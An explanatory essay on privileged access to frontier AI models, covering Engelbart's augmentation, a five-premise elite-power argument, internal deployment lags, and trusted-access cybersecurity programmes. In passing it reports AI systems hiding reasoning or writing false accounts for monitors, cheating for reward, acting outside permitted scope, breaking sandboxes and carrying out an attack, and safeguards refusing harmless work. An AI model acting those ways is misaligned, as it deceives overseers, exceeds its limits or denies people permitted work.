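# Privileged access to frontier AI and who gains from it

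## The argument and the terms it uses

Privileged access to frontier AI means using the strongest AI models earlier than other people can, or with fewer restrictions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The people with privileged access work for the companies that build the models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), for governments, or for customers those companies have chosen. Everyone else usually gets a model later, often in a version with more safeguards, and sometimes never gets it.

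The debate about this access centers on augmentation, which means using AI to increase what a person or group can do while people still set the aims and make the decisions. Some people who distrust AI systems that act on their own prefer augmentation because it leaves humans in charge, but their critics ask which humans those would be.

### Augmentation and bootstrapping

The idea of augmentation is much older than today's models. Engelbart set it out in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report that the Stanford Research Institute prepared for the US Air Force's office of scientific research. He defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions, including faster or better solutions and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. His main illustration is an architect working at a screen. A computer, which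 Engelbart calls the "clerk", draws the hillside site and the building as the architect specifies them, and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window.

Engelbart listed four "augmentation means": artifacts (physical tools, including computers), the language a person uses to frame the world, the methods a person uses to organise work, and training. He wanted to improve the trained person, tools, language and methods together, not the computer alone.

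Engelbart's report proposes augmenting computer programmers first. Most of his nine reasons are practical. For instance, a programmer's progress is easier to measure than a diplomat's, because a program either works or it doesn't. The ninth reason is strategic, because better programming tools would help the people developing them. Engelbart proposed that a group of four to six people build aids for their own programming and use each aid to build the next. He called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan, and it later became known as bootstrapping. In his 1968 public demonstration, which the Doug Engelbart Institute documents, he said the experimental system was for real-life use by the team developing it.

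At a later stage the plan divides the work in two. One activity, A2, makes tools for the researchers themselves, and Engelbart wanted it to have the best equipment available to a laboratory. Another, A3, adapts the results to the budgets and workplaces of ordinary users. He wrote that A2 lifts itself by its bootstraps and that its products are "siphoned to the world" through A3. So the 1962 plan already contains an inner group with the best tools and an outer world that later receives an adapted version. But the difficulty Engelbart foresaw at that point was that society might be slow to accept the new techniques and apply them to its most critical problems.

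The Doug Engelbart Institute is more open about the advantage to the inner group. It says that organisations that bootstrap "can gain tremendous competitive advantage" and also contribute to a worldwide improvement in people's collective ability to solve problems. Much of the dispute over privileged access is about whether the advantage to those organisations leads to the wider improvement. This has become a practical question because AI developers now bootstrap in Engelbart's sense, using their own models, some of them unreleased, to build the next ones. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same.

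### The objection in five premises

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) compared the two paths in *Technological Singularity*. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought the alternative, which he called intelligence amplification, should be easier because engineers could build on the human mind instead of having to understand and recreate one. He also thought it would let people take part in the change rather than watch it happen.

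Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be clearly safer, but he gave up that hope in the same essay. Amplifying individual humans, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that evolution has taught humans to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified person. But he acknowledged that much of the deadliness may be unnecessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises.

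That is a remark more than an argument. Written out in full, with present-day AI models in mind, the objection needs five premises.

1. Access is unequal. A small number of people can use stronger models than everyone else, or can use the same models earlier, more heavily or with fewer restrictions.
2. Better access adds much. People who have it achieve considerably more than they would with the next best model open to them.
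3. The lead lasts or grows. Others do not catch up before it matters.
4. The lead turns into power over others, and not only into more or better work.
5. The result empowers an elite rather than humanity, even after one counts what everyone else gains.

Conclusion: while access stays unequal, AI augmentation is a source of power for a few rather than for humanity.

Anyone who rejects one premise can reject the conclusion, so the exact requirements of each premise matter. Premise 2, which is easy to misread, concerns the augmentation gain, which is how much more people achieve with a given model than with the next best one open to them. For a lawyer who uses this month's best model, the gain is only the advantage over a lawyer who uses last season's. That gain can be small even if AI as a whole has transformed the legal profession.

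Premise 3 depends on the lag, the time between one group getting a level of capability and another group getting it. Even if the lag is constant, the lead it gives can change. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, expresses this as a ratio. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best internal model at time T, meaning the factor by which it speeds up work, and let δ be the lag. At time T, outsiders use the model that insiders had at T − δ, so the insiders' relative advantage is U(T) / U(T − δ). If uplift grows exponentially, with U(T) = e^(rT), this advantage is constant at e^(rδ). With a fixed lag of three months, the advantage grows each year if uplift grows faster than exponentially and shrinks if uplift grows more slowly.

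Bootstrapping is the main reason to think the first of these outcomes is too mild. The Doug Engelbart Institute contrasts an organisation that improves step by step with one that also improves how it improves, and so gets faster at every level. The counterargument is that rivals copy, and that anyone with the hardware can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Vinge's description of losers taking on the winners' tricks is an early version of this counterargument.

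Premise 4 shifts the objection from productivity to control. A chemist with a better model may find a drug sooner without narrowing anyone else's choices, so the objection needs some way for people who can do more to gain more control, whether through markets, politics or force. Premises 3 and 4 also interact, because a lead of a few months would be enough if its holders could turn it into a lasting advantage before it closed. If they could not, even a ten-year lead would matter little.

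The last premise is partly a value judgement. Two people can agree on every fact about who gained what and still disagree about the premise, because one cares whether everybody is better off than before and the other cares whether the gap between the top and the rest has grown.

Even if all five premises hold, the argument does not support choosing autonomous AI over augmentation, because the same few companies would build the autonomous systems and use them first. If the argument succeeds, it shows that keeping humans in charge does not necessarily keep humanity as a whole in charge.

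### From the end of training to general release

For some years after ChatGPT appeared, launching a model meant opening it to anyone. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology publication, reports that companies now release their most capable models first to people they trust, and to everyone else later, if at all. It compares this to phased trials of medicines and to lists of authorised weapons buyers.

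When training ends, the model exists only on the developer's machines, and the developer's own researchers can use it first. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without any release to outsiders. It may not begin immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November 2026, says that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. During the wait, researchers do not have to go back to the tools that the public has. They continue with the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A developer's staff may not all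 have the same access. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times, and a commenter under *Model access for third-parties* thought it plausible that companies will restrict their best models to ever fewer employees.

Testing overlaps with internal use and is the stage when outsiders first get access. Some are independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and others are US officials, since the government now reviews certain models before release. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them.

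The next stage is limited release, when selected customers get access, often through a trusted-access programme. Such a programme gives vetted organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is one example. Xataka reports that Google first opened Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers through a programme named Fairwind, and that, once the model had passed more safety tests, Google planned to extend access to paying customers and to subscribers of a plan that starts at 100 euros a month.

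General release is hard to define because companies sell to many customers long before they sell to all. Under *Model access for third-parties*, a model counts as widely deployed if pretty much anyone can buy its output, which is a workable test. A special contract with a drug company would not be enough. The example given is whether PauseAI UK, which campaigns against the developers' plans, could use the model.

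Many models never complete this path. Xataka reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, after the model had carried on with tasks outside its permitted scope in tests. A developer can also withdraw access it has already given, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to two models for almost three weeks in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. In either case the public cannot use the model, but the developer may still have it for research.

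### The five dimensions of the access gap

Most of the differences between these groups don't fit on a single scale from "no access" to "full access". *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), a position paper, notes that developers decide which aspects of a model to make available, from a chat window to the underlying parameters, and to whom, whether their own staff, regulators, safety organisations, other researchers or the public. *Model access for third-parties* uses the term "model access gap" for the difference in access between a developer's employees and outsiders such as safety researchers and auditors, and deliberately excludes the public from the definition. It also lists five mechanisms that could create the gap, in decreasing order of expected severity: a developer never releases its best model, releases it late, restricts it with refusals, prices or rations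 it out of reach, or withholds the techniques (such as further training on a particular task) that get the most out of it.

An access gap is the difference between the frontier AI that one group can use and what another can use, in timing, capability, safeguards, volume and information. The term is broader than the question of elites because it applies to any two groups, including the public.

Timing is the simplest of the five. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, cites a statement by Amodei that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Anyone who could use Mythos during those months had access up to four months before the public.

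Capability is the strength of the best model a group can use. In late June 2026, according to *Model access for third-parties*, the public could not buy access to the most powerful internal models at any price. Timing and capability gaps often have the same cause, but a model that is never released creates only a capability gap, because others cannot get access by waiting.

Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and monitors that limit what a model will do for a user. Two groups can use the same model on the same day with different safeguards. For example, according to Xataka, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and research on AI models.

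Volume is how much a group can use a model. An outside laboratory might have the same model as the developer's staff but be unable to use it as much, because of a cap on requests. Volume matters more as models take on longer tasks, since a user can then put many copies to work at once.

Information covers what a group knows about a model, including how it reaches its answers and what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from customers. Xataka reports that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract that reasoning and attributed the campaign in part to people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Information can be useful even to someone who doesn't use the model. Someone who learns in March what a model will be able to do in June can plan for it before others can.

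### How the gap differs from wealth, skill and computing power

Money can buy more use of a model and sometimes earlier access, as the plan for Gemini 4 Argon shows, but it can't buy a model that the developer refuses to sell. Access is privileged if a stranger with enough money would also need permission from the developer or a government to get the same thing on the same terms. If money alone would be enough, the advantage comes from wealth. The distinction can blur, because a price that only a handful of organisations can pay excludes others about as effectively as a list of approved customers. *Model access for third-parties* expects frontier models to become more expensive to use, but is optimistic that philanthropic money could cover the cost for safety groups if developers sold to them without a markup.

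Skill is separate from access. Of Engelbart's four means of augmentation, access concerns the artifact, while method and training belong to the user, so two people with identical accounts can get very different results. Access can also build skill, because people who use a strong model for four months before everyone else starts gain that much more practice. Their advantage in skill may remain after the access gap closes, so it does not prove that the gap is still open.

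Computing power, meaning the chips on which models run, determines how much a person can do with a model they can already use. A university with a large cluster can run open-weight models around the clock, but it can't use its chips to run a model whose parameters are held only on a developer's servers. A developer that owns both an unreleased model and the chips to run it has both advantages, and can give its own researchers more usage than it sells to any customer.

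### Three hard cases

A safety tester who may use a model only to probe it is, on paper, among the most privileged people outside the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give evaluators versions with minimal safeguards. A commenter under *Model access for third-parties* also points out that METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release. But the same discussion separates access to study a model from access to use it for one's own work. A tester who may only study the model gets no augmentation gain from it, so any account of the access gap also has to include what a person may use the model for.

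The tester does gain information, and perhaps some influence. *Let's have more partial insiders*, another LessWrong post, treats influence over a company's decisions as one mark of an insider, and also discusses what binds a person: a confidentiality agreement, a shareholding, or the awkwardness of criticising friends. An evaluator with no stake in the company and a duty to publish differs a good deal from an employee on these counts. Evaluators also can't count on special treatment. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone familiar with the arrangements at Apollo, another testing organisation, wrote that Apollo had no access to Fable without the strict safeguards on AI research. A tester therefore has an advantage in information, and usually in timing and safeguards, but this supports premise 2 only if the permission extends to ordinary work.

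The second case is a subscriber who pays for more use of a public model. The access gap is only in volume, though it can make a real difference to what the subscriber gets done. Anyone with the money can subscribe, so the gap reflects unequal wealth and the access is not privileged. It would be privileged if the subscription also brought a stronger model or the same model weeks earlier, or if the company chose which applicants could subscribe.

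Suppose that a developer gives a hospital a version of a model that refuses fewer biology requests, while the public version keeps its full safeguards. The hospital has privileged access, because another buyer could not get that version by paying for it. What the hospital gains depends on what the public version was refusing. Safeguards sometimes block harmless work. A researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, wrote under *Model access for third-parties* that Fable often blocked work that involved only reviewing documents and thinking things through, and attributed some of the refusals to the biology filters. If the hospital's version only removes mistaken refusals like these, it gives doctors what the developer would have been content for anyone to have. If it answers questions that the developer considers dangerous in most hands, the hospital has a capability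 that the developer deliberately withholds from others.

In both versions, the people who benefit most may be patients, who have no access at all. A definition that counted privileged access as a harm would prejudge the hospital's case. The access gap therefore has to be a neutral description. That description establishes premise 1, but the other four premises need their own evidence.

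## Developers' own staff and the models they use before release

AI companies' staff usually have a new frontier model months before the public does. In the few cases with known dates, the gap is about three to ten months. The dates for two older OpenAI models come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders of the non-profit Redwood Research. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its first internal date comes from its system card (Anthropic's account of the model's abilities and risks), as quoted by the forum user joanv in *joanv's shortform*. Its later dates come from a post on X by Amodei, as reported in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). The dates for three newer Anthropic models come from the Indian Express, which took them from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report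 on an 11-week investigation.

| Model | End of training or first internal use | Limited release | General release | Basis for the internal date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unreleased 2022" (Anthropic) | 2022 | None reported | Never | METR, with access to company data |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining ended about August 2022 | No date | March 2023 | Buck and Anders |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Existed by November 2023, as "Q*" | No date | September 2024 | Buck and Anders |
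| Claude Mythos Preview and its class (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, early version | Before June 2026, to partners in cyber defence | June 2026 | System card and Amodei: the company's word alone |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | None reported | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | METR, with access to company data |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August–September 2026 | None reported | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | METR, with access to company data |
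| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September–October 2026 | None reported | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | METR, with access to company data |

The intervals start at different stages of development. For GPT-4, the interval starts at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when OpenAI still had months of further training and testing to do. For o1, it starts with a project that may have been some way from a finished model. For Mythos, it starts with staff using an early version of the model. In each case, insiders had something less polished than what the public eventually got.

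Amodei wrote in his post that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He was answering criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and he listed the delay among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially. He wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic's own researchers could use the model during those months, so the delay that cost the company revenue also gave its staff a head start. Outsiders learned about the model before they could use it. Cuofano (2026), in *Anthropic Just Redefined the AI Frontier*, dates the system card to 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

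Release dates are public, but only Anthropic can confirm what happened in February. The dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 are somewhat better supported because METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, though it still depended on Anthropic for the data. The weakest date may be November, when Anthropic says it had planned to start pretraining its next model before moving the start to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the November date. It accepts that something did move, because Anthropic also disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

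Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its report. METR used codenames that don't match any product, so outsiders can't tell whether either release grew out of one of the three newer models, Models 2, 3 and 4. If one did, it came out between a few weeks and four months after training ended. If neither did, Anthropic still had three finished models that no ordinary customer could use.

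### The debate over keeping models internal

Some future models may never be released. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for Axios, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. People at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some think the companies should stop training new ones. Others favour keeping the strongest models internal while selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics.

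The employees worry mostly about control. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating for the reward. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false account for their monitors.

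Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't judge how many of them have worked with the models. The account gives no measurement for "far more powerful", and alarmed people have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Still, parts of the account have support elsewhere. METR confirms that Anthropic has unreleased models, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has paused new frontier releases until it gets better at flagging misuse. Tech Trenches describes the pause as covering only some newer models, which fits better with the releases of 9 November.

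OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. In that reply, the spokesperson did not dispute that stronger models exist or that staff are arguing about them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is some evidence for the spokesperson's main point, because unreleased OpenAI models carried it out.

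In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building its successor. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doubts they would catch it corrupting the next model's training data. I find no easy answer to this for a company that cites safety as its reason to keep using a model privately. But a company may also have commercial reasons, which Patel's argument doesn't address.

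### A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mills says that a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a "research" version of Claude that the company has not released. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years.

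So far this is only a claimed proof. Mills reports that the mathematician presented it, but does not report that anyone outside Anthropic has confirmed it. Claimed proofs of famous conjectures often have gaps, which specialists can take months to find. A version in a formal language, which a computer can check line by line, would be much stronger evidence.

Even if the proof is correct, it's unclear how far this was augmentation, because Mills doesn't describe how the work was divided. If a mathematician supplied the main ideas and used Claude to work out the details, that would fit Engelbart's picture of the architect and the clerk. If Claude found the argument more or less alone, the human contribution was mainly to choose the problem.

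The case supports the premise that access is unequal, since number theorists elsewhere could not have tried the same tool. It is weaker evidence of how much the better model added. To find out, someone would have to give the best public model the same problem, with similar expert help and as much computing power.

Every mathematician can use a published proof, so the insider's advantage is mostly the credit for being first. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would stay unreleased for months. In 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems. Companies have been willing to publish results in pure mathematics while withholding the models that helped produce them. They have less reason to publish when the result is a better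 way to train models.

### Why the gap might widen

Some argue that insiders will pull further ahead as models learn to do the work of engineers and researchers. A company can use such models to build better ones, and selling access would give its rivals the same help. AI Frontiers made this point in August 2025, citing Google, where AI already generated more than 25% of new code and engineers had an internal-only assistant trained on the company's data. Patel adds that a leading company would expect far more long-term revenue from reaching superintelligence first than from selling slightly more access to its current models.

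Releasing a model is taking more work. A company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure deployment with cloud partners, and involve its lawyers and press office. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as making slides or animated videos. This work takes effort away from building the next model.

Patel also expects releasing models to become politically difficult. He thinks AI is probably only a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If every release then threatened another group of workers, companies might prefer to keep improving their models privately. Even if the delay before release stayed the same, the gap in capability between internal and public models would grow as progress sped up.

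Competition has so far limited the gap between internal and released models, but this pressure might weaken too. Buck and Anders suggest that a company whose AI models sped up its research could move solidly ahead of its rivals. It would then feel less pressure to release new models, and could let its products fall further behind the models it used internally.

Much of this depends on AI speeding up research substantially. The best outside evidence for that is METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. The point about release work seems weaker to me. Building interfaces and classifiers is largely software work, so the models that speed up research should speed it up too. The extra safety testing and the political risk would be harder to reduce this way.

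### Revenue, rivals and investors

A company can't withhold everything, because somebody has to pay for the research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, one of which is that it has made deals for $500 billion of computing power. Customers or investors will have to cover commitments on that scale long before any superintelligence earns money. Amodei has another reason to stay in the market. In his "race to the top", recruits, customers and journalists are supposed to notice Anthropic's good practices and press its competitors to match them, and he thinks this works better when Anthropic is the leading company.

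However, a developer needs good products to earn revenue, and these need not include its best internal model, because customers choose between the models on sale. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same autumn that METR was studying its unreleased models. Tech Trenches observes that the products Anthropic could sell that quarter arrived on schedule, while the delayed training run was not visible to outsiders.

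Competition pushes developers more directly to shorten the gap between staff access and release. OpenAI could wait seven months after pretraining before it released GPT-4 because nobody else had anything comparable. Buck and Anders, writing while Mythos was still restricted, thought that companies were releasing most models fairly soon after training and testing, and that OpenAI probably could no longer wait that long. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic holds a model back for long, its customers may soon be able to buy something similar from Google.

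That protects the public only while at least one strong developer keeps releasing its best models. If all of them held their best models back, whether by agreement or on government orders, none would lose customers to the others.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Its shares nevertheless rose about 7% on the morning that the pretraining delay made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Delaying a training run is also different from refusing to sell a finished model, and it would take a long hold on a valuable product to test investors' patience.

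The dates so far don't show that the time between internal use and public release is getting longer. Mythos reached the public after three to four months, sooner than GPT-4 or o1 did. But if METR's estimate is right, AI progressed about as much in those months as it would have in six to eight months at the pace before October 2025. The holds on release in late 2026 could be the start of longer delays, but they are too recent to establish a trend.

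### What insiders know

Staff also learn things that outsiders hear later or never. In his post with Anders, Buck estimates how useful this private information would be to him if his aim was to help AI go well. His median guess is that what he would learn privately from a job at OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful as knowing now everything he would otherwise know in 2.5 months. This is close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

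The estimate would probably be larger for most people, because Buck already hears industry rumours and often talks to researchers at the leading companies. A legislator or a teacher would know much less to begin with. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of using new models and covers only information that helps with AI safety. Someone who wanted to trade shares or design a competing product would care about different secrets.

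Buck most values inside knowledge of how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do. Very little is public, for instance, about how they do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He cares less about secret algorithms, because open-weight models are not far behind and reveal many of the methods. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's best size to the amount of training data. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

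Insiders can still be badly wrong. The success of ChatGPT surprised the people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most employees of US companies seem to have expected. An employee also sees only one company's secrets and has to rely on gossip for the rest.

The speed of AI research is now inside information. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this case could be made from public models alone. METR could see the unreleased models' scores because Anthropic let it, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

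Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. The people with full access don't have a clear answer either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

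Buck and Anders expect the information advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes companies to release sooner, and then perhaps to become much larger once AI greatly speeds up research. They worry that if a great deal of progress could happen in two months of secrecy, the public might not hear of a safety decision until it was too late to change it.

### Computing power and differences among staff

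Even after a model's release, its developer can still use it far more than the public does. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, says that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public, and so can do much more even with the same models. The figure is offhand, and he doesn't say which members of the public he means. Calvin likewise complains of "massive" internal spending on computing power for AI research but gives no amount. METR saw data on Anthropic's spending on AI agents over time, but its detailed description of the data is redacted. Outsiders therefore know that the difference is large but have no reliable measure of it.

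Staff within a company don't share these advantages equally. Buck and Anders note that companies keep some information within particular teams. They guess that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. In its work at Anthropic, METR dealt mainly with two researchers who it believed had the company's fullest view of how much AI was accelerating research. Its productivity figures for people using the most capable internal model suggest that not everyone at Anthropic uses that model.

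An employee's access can depend as much on their work as on their rank. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, safety researchers can use a new model in their work, but colleagues trying to make future models more capable cannot. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

People outside a developer's staff can also gain access to its internal models. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

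Some of the employees who spoke to Mills had access to unreleased models but did not decide whether to release them. They knew the models well enough to fear the consequences of release, and they also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

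## Selected customers, early testers and paid tiers

After a developer's own staff, approved customers are usually the next to use a restricted model. In 2026 most of these customers worked in cybersecurity, and a smaller group worked in the life sciences. The year's best-known trusted-access programme began with about 50 invited organisations. By October, a freelance researcher with a paid subscription could apply online to its successor.

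### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the outside launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

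Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.) At those prices, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would have cost $3,750. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each initial participant if divided evenly. The main barrier for these organisations was therefore getting an invitation. Anthropic also donated $4 million. Notebookcheck reports that $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and the rest to the Apache Software Foundation.

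On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were in more than 15 countries and many worked in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. The company looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times, reports that the new members included Samsung and NATO.

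A less direct kind of access followed on 21 August, when Anthropic began running Claude Security, its code-scanning product for large customers, on Mythos 5. These customers get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't give Mythos instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. The restriction prevents customers from requesting an attack, but it also means that they get safer software without their programmers being able to use the model for other work.

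In October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only weaker models. It also moved the Glasswing members into the programme's top tier. Anthropic released the newest version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, so the same scan would now cost $1,200.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

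In June, about nine weeks after the Glasswing partners got access to Mythos, Anthropic gave the public most of its capabilities by releasing the same model with added safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes Fable 5's safeguards as conservative and says that Mythos 5 dropped them in areas such as cybersecurity.

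Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards largely sacrificed precision and blocked cybersecurity work that could help defenders as well as attackers.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security tasks, such as writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system). Older Anthropic models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. It says the safeguards are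 as robust as before. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared had been stopping harmless work.

People working outside the restricted fields, such as a programmer writing accounting software, gain almost nothing from using Mythos instead of Fable. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

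Even in security, permission to use a model without its safeguards can matter more than which model it is. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities its models could find again. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, but Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 may therefore have been an approved defender's best tool for this kind of search until Mythos 5.2, which found 89.6%. The public could also use Opus 5.5, but with its safeguards on.

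### What applicants have to show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the programme's three tiers in detail. The programme's rules refer to penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find out how an intruder could get in.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
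| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it has certain protections, which for the upper tiers include background checks and control over its testers' devices. Testing firms also need evidence of their competence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent published finding. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document past work. That shuts out a six-month-old firm with nothing published in its own name, however good its testers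 are. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

Approval lifts only the cybersecurity safeguards, and only as far as the tier allows. Life scientists apply to a separate programme. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Members may work on their own organisation's systems but need further approval to work for clients. They can't yet sell a product that lets customers give the model instructions.

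Members also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and people may review what its automated checks flag. Some customers who were already exempt from data retention can stay exempt. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Access to OpenAI's security models depends on approval, and the company tells applicants that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. These programmes therefore involve privileged access as well as wealth.

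### Astra, Argon and what has opened since

OpenAI gave more people access sooner than Glasswing did. In April, when Glasswing included about 50 organisations, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The scheme now governs access to Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security programme.

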